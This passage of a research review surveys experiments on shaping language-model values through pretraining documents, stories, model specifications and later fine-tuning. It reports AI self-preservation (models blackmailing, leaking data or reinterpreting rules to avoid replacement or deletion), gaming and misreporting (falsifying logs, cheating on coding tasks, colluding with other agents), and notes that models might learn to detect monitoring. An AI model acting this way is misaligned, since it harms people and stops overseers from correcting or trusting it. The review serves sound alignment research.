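Tice and colleagues also ran two tests in which they trained the finished models further. In the first, they used about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, as a developer might to improve a model's skills, and the misalignment rates stayed roughly the same. An early draft had reported that the unfiltered and misaligned-documents models returned to their old rates, but the team withdrew that finding after repeating the test with more data. The second test was for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. The aligned documents did not protect against it.

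### Removing text or adding it

The fall in the misalignment rate from 45 to 31 per cent after filtering reflects the loss of nearly all text about AI, including neutral and technical text. It is usually cited as evidence that science-fiction villains do harm, because the filtered corpus is the closest in the experiment to one without them, but the filter was much broader. It removed any document that contained a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "large language models", and any that mentioned a robot or similar being alongside a word such as "kills" or "manipulates". Phrases such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" were among the most common triggers. The researchers accepted many false alarms so that the filter would catch all 230 examples of conflict between people and intelligent non-humans in a set they had labelled by hand. It flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining documents.

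Adding aligned documents worked better than filtering, and doing both helped little more. Among base models trained with aligned documents throughout, filtering the rest of the corpus lowered the misalignment rate on article questions from 9 to 4 per cent. After tuning, the rates were 9 per cent without filtering and 7 per cent with it. When the aligned documents came at the very end, the tuned model did slightly worse with the filtered corpus (12 per cent) than with the ordinary one (9 per cent).

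Tice and colleagues think the content of the documents explains this. In many of them, the AI considers the harmful action, sees why it would be useful and decides against it. The filtered model was trained on almost no examples of an AI in a high-stakes situation, so its training data gave it little basis for choosing either way. They still think it is useful to filter out specific information, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching.

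Most custom builders start from a finished base model, so adding documents is their only option anyway.

### Five thousand novels about helpful AI

If good examples help, fiction seems an obvious way to supply them. Hyperstition AI, a project led by Aaron Silverbook, takes its name from the idea that writing about something can help bring it about. Silverbook's *Silicon Morality Plays* presents 5,000 AI-generated novels that retell existing plots with a helpful AI added, including a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal AI companion. Language models produced about 2,000 of the plot outlines by summarising popular public-domain works, and the rest came from a collection of plot summaries. Silverbook borrowed plots because models that invented their own tended to stray from the story and write past its natural end.

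Tice and colleagues added 5,219 retellings of this kind, about 880 million tokens, to the midtraining of a filtered model. That model did much worse on the misalignment questions than a model given the scenario-based documents.

A second corpus was meant to avoid the bad reputation of AI altogether. *Special Persona Training*, the project's follow-up report, describes 40,000 stories about a benevolent being with a made-up name that appears nowhere else in the corpus. The stories are set in places such as ancient Egypt, Song dynasty China and Elizabethan England, and each illustrates three principles from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Some principles were awkward to dramatise. For example, stories about reducing the risk of human extinction tended to feature a cartoonish villain who wanted to end the world.

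Tice's team trained a model on 28,872 of these stories and then told it that it was one of the beings. Its misalignment rate was lower than the unfiltered model's but well above that of models trained on the scenario-based documents. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the stories, because the model was also trained on a filtered corpus, and filtering alone lowers the rate. *Special Persona Training* calls the result mildly positive, but its author became more pessimistic about fiction and now expects dense, repetitive statements of how the character behaves to work better.

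That may be right, since most of the words in a novel are about scenery, plot and other people. But the scenario-based documents also resembled the test questions far more closely than the stories did. Because the experiment changed both the form of the documents and their similarity to the test, we can't tell whether fiction is poor training material or whether the models learned something from these stories that the test did not measure. The models may also have been too small to apply a lesson from a gentle story to a dilemma about shutdown.

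Stories did help in experiments with much larger models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude models on documents about Claude's constitution, either alone or with about 12,000 stories in which an AI behaves admirably. The stories totalled 30 million tokens, a small fraction of the length of the Hyperstition novels. Many described ordinary difficult conversations, and the narration emphasised the AI's reasons and state of mind. In the tests, the model was in charge of a task and had a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Adding the stories cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers do not know whether the emphasis on state of mind mattered or whether any stories about a kind, ethical AI would have had the same effect.

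This suggests that the first team's stories in the invented example should show the AI facing a real temptation to resist correction and explain why it accepts correction anyway. A corpus in which an obliging robot only helps in the background may have very little effect.

### OpenAI's larger test

A 6.9-billion-parameter model with a short assistant stage is very different from a commercial product. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same documents under more realistic conditions. The team started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents, about 340 million tokens, and another on 230,000 of the misaligned ones. A third copy, the baseline, skipped this step.

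One of the aligned documents is a film outline in which an AI called Astra reviews code from another AI and chooses honesty over deception. One of the misaligned documents imitates a news feature about an AI monitor that notices a security flaw and keeps quiet.

All three copies then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions whose answers a program can check. The team left out safety training so that it would not hide the effect of the documents. The three models ended up about equally capable.

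On the original two-choice questions, the aligned-documents model did best, followed by the baseline and then the misaligned-documents model, as expected. All three models chose the aligned action much more often than in the original experiment, and the gaps between them were smaller. The gaps narrowed further on the textbook questions.

On five of seven chat tests, by contrast, the aligned and misaligned documents led to similar scores. The tests included compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, deception in real ChatGPT conversations, and willingness to blackmail someone to avoid replacement. The aligned-documents model did better on blackmail, but the misaligned-documents model did better on concern for human well-being. Both models matched or beat the baseline on every test, with large gains on blackmail and well-being.

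OpenAI suggests that documents about AI misbehaviour, whether the AI in them behaves well or badly, may make the subject more prominent in the model and so make later training more effective. This would fit the odd result in the smaller experiment, where early misaligned documents led to a better model after tuning. But the baseline had no extra documents. A fourth copy trained on 340 million tokens about something else would have shown whether the subject mattered.

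In the last set of tests, the models worked on tasks where they could secretly break rules, falsify logs or cheat on coding problems that had no honest solution. On average, the three models did not differ significantly. The aligned-documents model was the best of the three at avoiding log falsification and collusion with other AI agents, and the worst on a task that involved checking a long document.

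A member of the original team was more hopeful, replying that the effect on the two-choice questions had survived heavy reinforcement learning and that scores had improved on chat and on some of the task-based tests closest to the documents. They accepted that descriptions of good behaviour carry over poorly to tasks, and that the similar gains from both kinds of document suggested an effect of prominence rather than the model adopting a good character. They added that the dataset had taken about three days to make and that a better one could do much more.

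That last point is fair, since a quickly made dataset doesn't show how well the method could work. The task-based improvements are weaker support. With several tests and no overall difference, some scores will rise and others fall by chance, and nobody had predicted which scores the documents would improve.

OpenAI lists further reasons for caution about its result. More text, or text added earlier, might have worked. Documents full of AI tests could teach a model to recognise a test, which would raise its scores without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Other kinds of document might do better, such as those used in model spec midtraining, which explain the values a developer intends.

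The result means that the first team would learn little about how Model A behaves as an agent with access to email and files from a good score on questions resembling the team's stories. The documents had their clearest effect on the test most like them, which is also the easiest kind of test for a small team to write.

### How much pretraining matters

Critics accused the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, of helping to cause the misalignment that the scenario describes, so the group has a stake in this question. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, written before the experiments above, argues that pretraining has a minor influence on a model's values. Claude does not behave like the Terminator, despite all the science fiction on the web. It shows an interest in altruism and animal welfare that its maker, Anthropic, shares but most writers on the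 web do not. Even unwanted traits such as flattery tend to come from what later training rewarded.

The group expects that influence to shrink as developers spend more of their computing power on reinforcement learning. In its scenario, training on hard problems produces an AI that wants to succeed at tasks and treats everything else as an annoying constraint, even if the pretraining corpus contains no stories about evil robots.

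AI Futures Project also discusses a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained one copy of Claude on fake documents reporting that Claude constantly cheats on its tasks, and another on documents reporting that it never does. The first copy cheated more when it had the chance. Even simple training aimed at behaviour removed most of the difference, although a slight increase in cheating remained in one condition.

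The later experiments support part of this argument. In OpenAI's test, continued reinforcement learning raised the scores on every chat test except blackmail, and the documents had less effect on tests that resembled them less. But the gap between 34 and 9 per cent after identical SFT and DPO shows that pretraining can leave a large difference on at least one measure. The group also guesses that a stage's share of computing power roughly indicates its share of influence, but admits it has no formal argument for this. The late-stage documents count against the guess, because they made up less than a thousandth of the training tokens but cut the base model's misalignment rate from 45 to 1 per cent.

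AI Futures Project's claim that one more scenario would make little difference is better supported. The misaligned-documents model trained on 5.5 billion tokens of such text, equal to more than 400,000 essays of 10,000 words each, and its rate rose by only six points. If later evidence shows a serious effect, the group would want companies to clean their training data, which is more practical than asking the public to stop discussing the risks. It adds that such an effect would be good news, because developers could then write a million stories about well-behaved AIs.

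Anthropic gives pretraining a larger role. In its tests, Claude Opus 4 and other models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that safety training had covered chat conversations but not situations where the model acts by itself, and that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, most likely from science fiction. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that safety training had attached good behaviour specifically to the Claude character. Training on a large set of constitution documents and positive stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefits of the constitution documents also lasted through reinforcement learning. However, that reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, while OpenAI's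 had no safety component.

When the company announced the work, it said it believed the blackmail originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* argues that the research does not show this. The model could have learned blackmail from stories about people, such as a disgruntled employee facing dismissal, and the scenario practically gives the model the compromising information. Alternatively, reinforcement learning could have given it a weak drive for power. Enough positive stories might overwhelm either tendency, so their success does not show which one the model had.

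The objection is sound, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Defenders of Anthropic reply that the stories at least show that what a model learned before assistant training affects its later behaviour. That is also true, but it is a weaker claim than the one about evil AI. Testing the stronger claim would require two large models, one of them pretrained without stories about evil AI but with everything else, including the stories about human blackmailers. The filtered model in the 6.9-billion-parameter experiment comes closest, but the filter also removed most neutral text about AI, and the model was too weak for the blackmail test.

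The same critic doubts that filtering would protect anyone from a much more capable system, because such a system could work out that power is useful for almost any goal even if its corpus never included the idea. The critic would still leave out stories about psychotic AIs, but would keep essays that explain the reasoning behind the risks. If a company knowingly trained a dangerous AI on old science fiction, the critic would hold the company responsible, not the novelists.

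### When later training points the other way

Newer studies have reused the documents or the method without repeating the original pretraining runs. *Social Priors* (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on both sets of documents to compare them with its own corpus, which describes the people who use AI. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) applies the approach to a single value, compassion for animals, and is closer to what someone building a custom model might try.

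Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran the hardest test so far in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using models of up to 110 billion parameters. They asked what happens when the documents favour one behaviour and a few later examples favour the opposite. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter with rules for sharing out the work fairly, and another described dispatchers who maximise profit. The researchers midtrained each model on 190 million tokens from one set, then trained it on general conversations, and then on 8,192 example decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

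The documents determined which motive the models followed when the two conflicted. The model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and the one trained on profit documents chose profit 92 per cent of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with decisions that favoured the opposite motive. After this change, the charter model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46 per cent of the time.

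In conversation, the two versions of the charter model were hard to tell apart. Both knew the rules and endorsed them about equally often. Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a different model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points over a control when the next stage was training on supervised examples, but by only 8 points when it was reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When reinforcement learning included written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then hired the cheaper crew.

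The results come from one simple, fictional setting, and mostly from single runs. The documents described rules and motives, which differs slightly from telling stories about good or bad AIs. But the finding helps explain why the effect lasted so well in the 6.9-billion-parameter experiment. The Olmo 3 safety examples hardly touched on deception or power-seeking, so little in the later training contradicted the documents.

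If a small share of the preferred replies in Model A's public preference dataset show an assistant dismissing correction, training on them could undo much of the stories' effect. The finished model might still praise human oversight when asked about it.

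## Experiments that add documents explaining the intended values

Instead of stories about well-behaved AIs, a builder can write documents that set out the values a model should have and the reasons for them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested this approach. Its name comes from the model spec, a developer's written description of how its model should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is one example. The method has four steps:

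1. The builder writes a specification that describes the behaviour wanted and, ideally, the reasons for it.
2. A language model writes a large and varied set of documents that discuss the specification. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* mentions internal memos, research reports, blog posts and case studies.
3. The builder trains a base model on these documents with ordinary next-token prediction.
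4. The builder then runs SFT on example conversations in which the assistant behaves as the specification asks.

The documents should teach the model what the specification contains and why, and the conversations should teach it to act accordingly.

The second step takes the most work. Baines and colleagues drew on this method for their invented trading charter and described their pipeline in detail. They split the charter into small components and spread these over 36 subject areas and 68 types of document, from incident reports to oral histories. A model drafted each document, criticised its own draft and rewrote it from scratch. Another model then checked, among other things, that the document stated the rule correctly and added no new ones. About four in five documents passed.

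### The same cheese preferences, two different values

Li and colleagues first tried the method on a morally neutral subject, preferences about cheese. They wrote conversations in which an assistant states preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone could hold these preferences because they like affordable things, because they like American things, or just because of taste.

The researchers wrote two specifications with the same cheese preferences. One explained the preferences by a concern for affordability and the other by attachment to American culture. They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1-8B base model on documents about the first specification and another copy on documents about the second. They then used SFT to train both copies on the same cheese conversations.

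The two models differed on subjects that the conversations never mentioned. The affordability model preferred cheaper and more accessible options in art, transport and fashion. The America model took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the intended value less strongly. Li and colleagues repeated the training four times with different random starting points.

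Even carefully written example conversations did not settle the model's values here, because they fitted more than one value and the earlier documents determined which one the model learned. Every base model has already learned from many documents that its builder never chose, and some of those could have the same effect. A reviewer who read only the example conversations could not predict the resulting values.

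The wording of the documents also mattered. According to The Decoder, they had to say that the assistant prefers cream cheese *because* it values affordability, not just mention the value and the behaviour in the same text.

The experiment leaves some doubt about what the cheese conversations contributed. Documents that praise American culture could make a model more pro-American by themselves. To separate the two effects, Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six small models and asked whether the documents had a larger effect when the cheese conversations followed. If T is the share of answers that express the value, they calculated:

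(T with both − T with conversations only) − (T with documents only − T with neither)

Suppose the documents alone raise pro-American answers from 30 to 45 per cent. If they produce the same rise in models that also get the cheese conversations, the result is zero, and the conversations have added nothing to the documents' effect. If they raise pro-American answers from 30 to 60 per cent in those models, the result is 15 points, which is the 30-point rise minus the 15-point rise.

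The America documents had an effect of 16 points on Llama, while the affordability documents had no clear effect. Mistral's Nemo model showed the reverse, with 20 points for affordability and no clear effect for America. Of the twelve combinations of model and value, six showed a clear positive effect, one was marginal and five showed no clear effect. Baines and colleagues trained each version only once and had to reconstruct some of the original materials, so they may have missed some real effects. But they found strong evidence that documents shift a model's values directly, and only patchy evidence that they change what it learns from later examples. This gives builders another reason not to rely on the examples to set the model's values.

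### An email agent that learns it may be replaced

Li and colleagues also tested the method on more dangerous behaviour, using scenarios in which the model handles a company's email and learns from the messages that it may be replaced. It could prevent this by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger.

The specification for this experiment dealt with self-preservation. It explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with little information about its situation should distrust the idea that ends justify means, and it drew on Buddhist thought about impermanence. The SFT conversations were single exchanges with a user, but in the test the model had to use tools, read a long series of messages and notice the temptation for itself.

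The researchers used two of Alibaba's finished assistants, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, instead of base models. For comparison, they trained other copies on the conversations alone. One version of this training added written reasoning about the specification to each reply, a technique adapted from OpenAI's "deliberative alignment". Baines and colleagues later reran the test on the released models. The table shows both sets of misalignment rates, in per cent.

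| Training | Qwen2.5, original | Qwen2.5, repeat test | Qwen3, original | Qwen3, repeat test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 68 | 67 | 54 | 51 |
| SFT with written reasoning | 48 | 48 | 14 | 14 |
| Documents, then SFT with written reasoning | 5 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

The documents greatly reduced misbehaviour in Qwen2.5. In Qwen3, SFT with written reasoning had already removed most of the misbehaviour, and adding the documents reduced it by only about three more points in the repeat test.

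The documents also reduced the need for written reasoning in the examples. On both models, training on the documents followed by SFT without reasoning beat SFT with reasoning but no documents. Some developers would rather not train a model's reasoning directly, because they want to read it later for signs of bad intentions.

Li and colleagues then varied the number of example conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach the same misalignment rate. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer without written reasoning and 10 times fewer with it. But when Qwen3 had plenty of examples with written reasoning, misalignment fell close to zero with or without the documents. The documents may add nothing there, or the test may be too easy to show what they add. A small team will probably have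 thousands of examples at most, the range in which the documents helped most.

The specification addressed the same temptation that the test presents. The experiment therefore shows that explaining why a model should accept replacement makes it less likely to fight replacement, in a setting unlike its training conversations. It does not show that the same documents would make a model more honest with customers, for example. The Decoder also points out that the study covered only one form of misalignment and did not test whether the effect persists after reinforcement learning.

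Baines and colleagues tested how well the effect withstood contrary examples, as they had with their trading charter, by replacing some of the SFT replies with ones that broke the specification. When 2 per cent of the replies were replaced, the misalignment rate of the document-trained Qwen2.5 rose from 6 to 31 per cent. The documents still helped at that level, since the rate without them was 65 per cent. When 20 per cent were replaced, the document-trained model's rate reached 67 per cent, the same as with no additional training. Qwen3 was more resistant and did not return to its starting rate until 80 per cent were replaced.

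The original study suggested that the method was more robust than this. But its chart of the same test starts at a misalignment rate of about 50 per cent for a combination of documents and SFT that scored 5 per cent elsewhere in the study, so the rate had little room to rise.

This is a practical problem for the second team in the invented example. If its members contradict their code of conduct in one judgement out of fifty, they supply about the same share of contrary examples. Preference pairs may not have the same effect as SFT replies, but the team should check its judgements against the code before training on them.

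### Explained rules, bare rules and more rules

A specification can rely on firm rules or on explanations that help a model use its judgement. Li and colleagues see this difference between OpenAI's published rules for its models and Anthropic's constitution. People have mostly debated the difference philosophically, but the researchers could test it by changing only the specification.

The experiment used three specifications built around the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added the values and reasons behind each rule, and the third broke each rule into many more specific ones until it was as long as the second. Training used the same number of tokens for all three.

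Both longer specifications led to less misbehaviour in the email scenarios than the bare rules did. Explanations had a clearer advantage over additional rules in preventing what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful act. For example, a model might treat its own deletion as an irreversible action that its rules tell it to prevent. With bare rules, policy misuse appeared in 20 per cent of cases for Qwen2.5 and 6 per cent for Qwen3. Adding more rules reduced these rates to 12 and 2 per cent, while adding explanations instead reduced them to 2 and 0 per cent.

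Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) made a similar comparison in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They gave gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, five rules in three forms. One form gave no reasons, another said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived them from loyalty to America. After reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking the rules, the three versions of the model behaved similarly on tests of misalignment and honesty.

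The two results may not conflict. In the third form, the model should avoid causing harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, which is a much weaker reason than most moral codes give. Li and colleagues wrote reasons that directly addressed the temptation in their test, and they did not follow up with training that rewarded the opposite behaviour. A reason may help only if it bears on the model's situation, but neither study varied only the quality of the reasons.

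A team writing its own code can therefore expect some benefit from adding detail of either kind. The Decoder reports that concrete guidance worked better than general principles such as telling a model to behave like an ethical human.

### Compassion for animals

The values in these experiments were either trivial or ones that AI companies already care about. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh tried to instil concern for animals, which most companies give little attention, in an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. They work at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a small organisation that wants AI systems to take animal welfare seriously.

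The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write about 2,500 documents from a template, which a program filled in with details from lists of 50 institutions, 40 subject areas and 8 document types. The documents resembled institutional reports and policy papers. They presented concern for animal welfare as part of competent decision-making and never told the reader to care about animals. They also stated that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. The researchers found appeals to trusted institutions especially effective. But because the program picked the institutions at random, the findings credited to them were invented, and a model that learns compassion this way may also learn false claims about real research bodies.

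For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on a similar number of questions about animals, paired with compassionate answers, as in ordinary SFT. The test had 26 questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife management and city planning. A judge model scored each answer on up to 13 criteria, including whether it considered the animals' interests and gave more weight to severe harms than to minor ones.

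The model trained on documents scored 76.8 per cent and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40.4 per cent. The researchers then trained both on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. After 2,500 of these examples, the scores were 47.9 and 41.7 per cent. After 5,000, they were 52.2 and 51.7 per cent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The early lead is hard to attribute to the document format, because the document model trained on 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the other model on only 0.19 million, since SFT trains only on the replies. Kutasov and colleagues made a closer comparison by turning documents about Claude's constitution into conversations with the same content. The documents taught the facts of the constitution better, but they did only slightly better on open-ended questions about the model's values.

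The fall from 76.8 to 47.9 per cent shows that ordinary tuning can remove much of what a model learned from the documents. The later figures are harder to interpret, because both models improved between 2,500 and 5,000 examples even though the new examples had nothing to do with animals. The researchers suspect that the different formats of the two datasets contributed to this. The test probably measures skill at answering questions as well as compassion. A third model trained only on the ordinary instructions would show how much of the final 52 per cent came from either set of animal data.

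Some effects did last. In a separate experiment, a model trained on the animal documents was also more compassionate towards people than a control model trained on documents about urban density, a subject with similar politics. The animal documents never mentioned people, and the difference remained after ordinary tuning. Ordinary SFT greatly reduced compassion for animals, but reinforcement learning with a general-purpose reward model did not. With the trading charter, reinforcement learning did more damage than SFT, so a builder cannot assume that either stage will preserve the intended values.

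The researchers also found that documents describing AI assistants as compassionate had a larger effect than documents praising animal welfare without mentioning AI. This fits the cheese result, where the documents had to connect the behaviour explicitly to its cause. In both cases, the text included information about the character the model would later play.

The choice of model to write the documents may also have mattered. With the same templates, the model trained on Gemini's documents scored 46.7 per cent, compared with 38.4 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.3 per cent for those by xAI's Grok-4-Fast. But the judge was also Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so the gap could reflect a bias towards its own style. The researchers trained only one model per writer and had not yet checked the judge's scores against human experts' scores.

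### Why OpenAI's test came out differently

These results look much better than OpenAI's, where documents about well-behaved AIs made no overall difference to how a model carried out tasks. The studies differ in several ways, and researchers have tested some of the possible explanations for the gap.

The studies differ in the content of their documents. OpenAI used fictional scenarios that showed an AI making the right choice, while Li and colleagues used documents that explained a specification. None of these studies put both kinds of document through the same training, so the effect of content alone remains untested. Baines and colleagues found some evidence that explanation by itself is weak. When they replaced worked examples of two charter rules with the same amount of general description of those rules, the documents did less to make the model follow them.

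Another explanation is the training that came afterwards. Li and colleagues followed the documents with conversations that showed the same values in action, whereas OpenAI left out safety training. This explanation has better support. In the email scenarios, documents alone were far less effective than documents combined with matching SFT. Baines and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by showing their models examples of five charter rules and covering two others only in the documents. Every model learned the five. The documents also improved compliance with the other two, but not reliably, raising it from 19 to 53 per cent in the largest model and from 26 to 37 per cent in a 27-billion-parameter one.

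Matching SFT is not strictly necessary, because Kutasov and colleagues sharply reduced blackmail by training a model on constitution documents and stories, and then only on general-purpose conversations. Their set of documents was large and carefully refined, which may have made up for the lack of matching SFT examples.

The choice of test also explains part of the contrast. The email scenarios come from the same family as the blackmail scenario in OpenAI's study, which was one of the few tests where OpenAI's aligned documents clearly helped. If OpenAI had reported only that test, its result would also have looked positive.

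Finally, the method may be sensitive to training details that reports often omit. In June 2026, a team at Google DeepMind applied it to Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model. The team spent many weeks without a good result, and the training often severely reduced the model's abilities. Eventually the documents improved results on most of the team's safety tests, while SFT on matching conversations improved results on all of them. The team thinks that starting from a pretrained model instead of a finished assistant helped, as did including explanations of how to weigh one trait against another, but it did not test these changes separately.

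O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble with a related method in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. Their documents taught a model that bad behaviour belongs only in a specially marked context, so that later training on bad advice inside that context would not cause bad behaviour outside it. The method worked on a 120-billion-parameter model, but not reliably on 30-billion and 550-billion-parameter models from the same family.

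In the Google DeepMind project, the models could list the desired traits well before they showed them in conversation, so the second team would learn little by asking Model B to recite its code of conduct. A better check would be to keep one article of the code in the essays but leave it out of the preference pairs, then see whether Model B follows that article when doing so has a downside.

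## Experiments that change the demonstrations and the preference data

The model trains on example conversations, also called demonstrations, and preference data after it trains on the documents. Either can strengthen, weaken or replace what it learned from the documents. Researchers have tested this by changing either the later data or the base model while keeping the other the same.

### How example conversations set a model's opinions

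*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the stances in models' answers through both stages. The study used 550 questions on 11 disputed topics, such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. The questions came from PRISM, a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries. At regular points during training, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. The researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92 per cent.

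They define a model's value on a topic as the average probability of each of the three stances. This measures what a model says when asked for its opinion, so it could miss a model that speaks warmly of immigration but handles an immigrant's visa application unfairly.

Bhatia and colleagues used SFT to train Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers written by an older OpenAI model. People use both to teach models to follow instructions, and neither is meant to teach opinions.

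Training on WildChat or Alpaca still changed the opinions the model expressed. On immigration, WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, and that share was already close to its peak after 9 per cent of the training. Alpaca raised the share of neutral answers by only 1 point and the share of supportive answers by 15.

The models had learned the stances in the data. About 72 per cent of the WildChat conversations on these topics were neutral, while 67 per cent of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Of 500 neutral WildChat conversations that the researchers examined more closely, 62 per cent were refusals of some kind and 38 per cent were balanced discussions. A builder who sees a high neutral score could easily mistake frequent refusals for even-handedness.

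Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* provides similar evidence from commercial models. The team applied only SFT to two pretrained Gemini models and compared them with the finished products, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The SFT-only and finished versions scored about the same on alignment dilemmas, refusals, cheating on a programming task and a set of behaviours in replies to 50,000 user prompts. The team had not expected this and does not claim that it holds for other model families.

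Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* describes how deleting bad demonstrations can fail. The researchers trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on 10,000 prompts from the Olmo 3 conversations. When the replies came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trained model tended to blackmail people in a test scenario and to doubt that the year was 2026. When the replies were the original Olmo ones instead, these traits largely disappeared.

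The team then dropped the 540 prompts where one of the replies involved role-play, which had almost no effect on blackmail. Keeping those prompts but replacing Gemini's replies with the Olmo ones removed most of the blackmail. Date confusion followed the same pattern when they tested the 734 prompts where a reply mentioned a date. The researchers aren't sure why dropping the prompts did so little. The remaining replies may contain milder versions of the trait, or they may suggest a character that would also have the trait. Either way, a builder who finds a bad demonstration should write a better reply to the same prompt instead of deleting the example.

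Demonstrations can pass on values even when their subject matter has nothing to do with values. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained Llama models to favour the survey answers of one group over another, such as Democrats over Republicans. Each of these models then answered 5,000 questions on school mathematics, general knowledge or common sense, and the researchers trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models' opinions differed in the same direction as their teachers', whichever set of questions the researchers used, and even when the smaller model came from a different family, Qwen or OLMo. A team that trains its model on a larger model's mathematics answers may therefore also pass on some of the larger model's political opinions.

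### Why preference tuning often changes so little

Bhatia and colleagues next tuned their models on two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 pairs each. They compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF, and simple preference optimisation (SimPO). SimPO resembles DPO but drops the comparison with the starting model. It trains the model to give the preferred reply a higher probability than the rejected one by a set margin, after adjusting for length.

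With UltraFeedback, the share of supportive answers on abortion rose by 5 points under PPO, 7 under DPO and 11 under SimPO. On immigration, it rose by 11, 2 and 18 points. The researchers describe the changes as minimal, which is fair for most of them but not for climate action under SimPO, where the share rose by 27 points.

They suspected that the data, more than the algorithms, explained the small changes. If both replies in a pair express the same opinion, preferring one of them teaches the model nothing about that opinion. They measured this difference, which they call the value gap, as the distance between the stances of the two replies:

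value gap = √[(s₁ − s₂)² + (n₁ − n₂)² + (o₁ − o₂)²]

Here s, n and o are the probabilities that a reply supports the topic, is neutral or opposes it, with 1 for the preferred reply and 2 for the rejected one. If GPT-4o gives the preferred reply probabilities of 80 per cent for support and 20 per cent for neutral, and the rejected one 70 and 30 per cent, the gap is 0.14. If one reply clearly supports the topic and the other clearly opposes it, the gap is 1.41, the largest possible.

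In both public datasets, most pairs had a gap close to zero. The replies differed mainly in length, tone and style. The Olmo 3 preference pairs probably have the same weakness, because in many of them the preferred reply is simply the one from a large model and the rejected reply is the one from a small model. The two replies could easily express the same opinion with different skill.

To test the explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had a Qwen model write two replies to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. They tuned some models with the supporting reply marked as preferred, and others with the opposing reply marked as preferred. The table shows how many percentage points the preferred stance rose for the 3-billion-parameter Llama that had trained on WildChat.

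| Topic and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0 | 53 | 15 |
| Immigration, oppose | 8 | 46 | 2 |
| Abortion, support | −1 | 84 | 43 |
| Abortion, oppose | 1 | 90 | 0 |
| Climate action, support | 5 | 44 | 24 |
| Climate action, oppose | 4 | 57 | 2 |

The DPO column shows that fewer than 10,000 pairs with a wide value gap could turn a mostly neutral model into one that nearly always took the preferred side in the data on abortion, whether for or against. With the same method, 61,000 ordinary pairs had moved support by 7 points.

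The table supports less certain conclusions about the algorithms. The researchers attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and they suggest that DPO mostly amplifies stances the model already takes. Their full results fit the suggestion about DPO poorly, because on six of the 11 topics DPO moved this model further towards opposition than towards support. They also used each method's recommended settings, which gave DPO a learning rate (the size of each training step) 20 times that of the other two. Some of DPO's advantage may come from those larger steps.

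PPO had a substantial effect when the model had trained on Alpaca instead. When the preference data favoured opposing replies, PPO moved the Alpaca version of Llama further towards opposition than DPO did on eight of the 11 topics, including immigration, where opposition rose by 37 points. One possible reason for the difference is that PPO can only reward replies that the model itself produces, and the WildChat version seldom took a side. However, the researchers report identical figures for the Alpaca version of Qwen, so one of the two sets is almost certainly a copying error.

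For the first team in the invented example, this means a popular public preference dataset will probably make Model A more fluent and polished without much effect on its attitude to human correction. The team's documents, the borrowed conversations and the base model will affect that attitude more.

### Uneven opinions and the order of training

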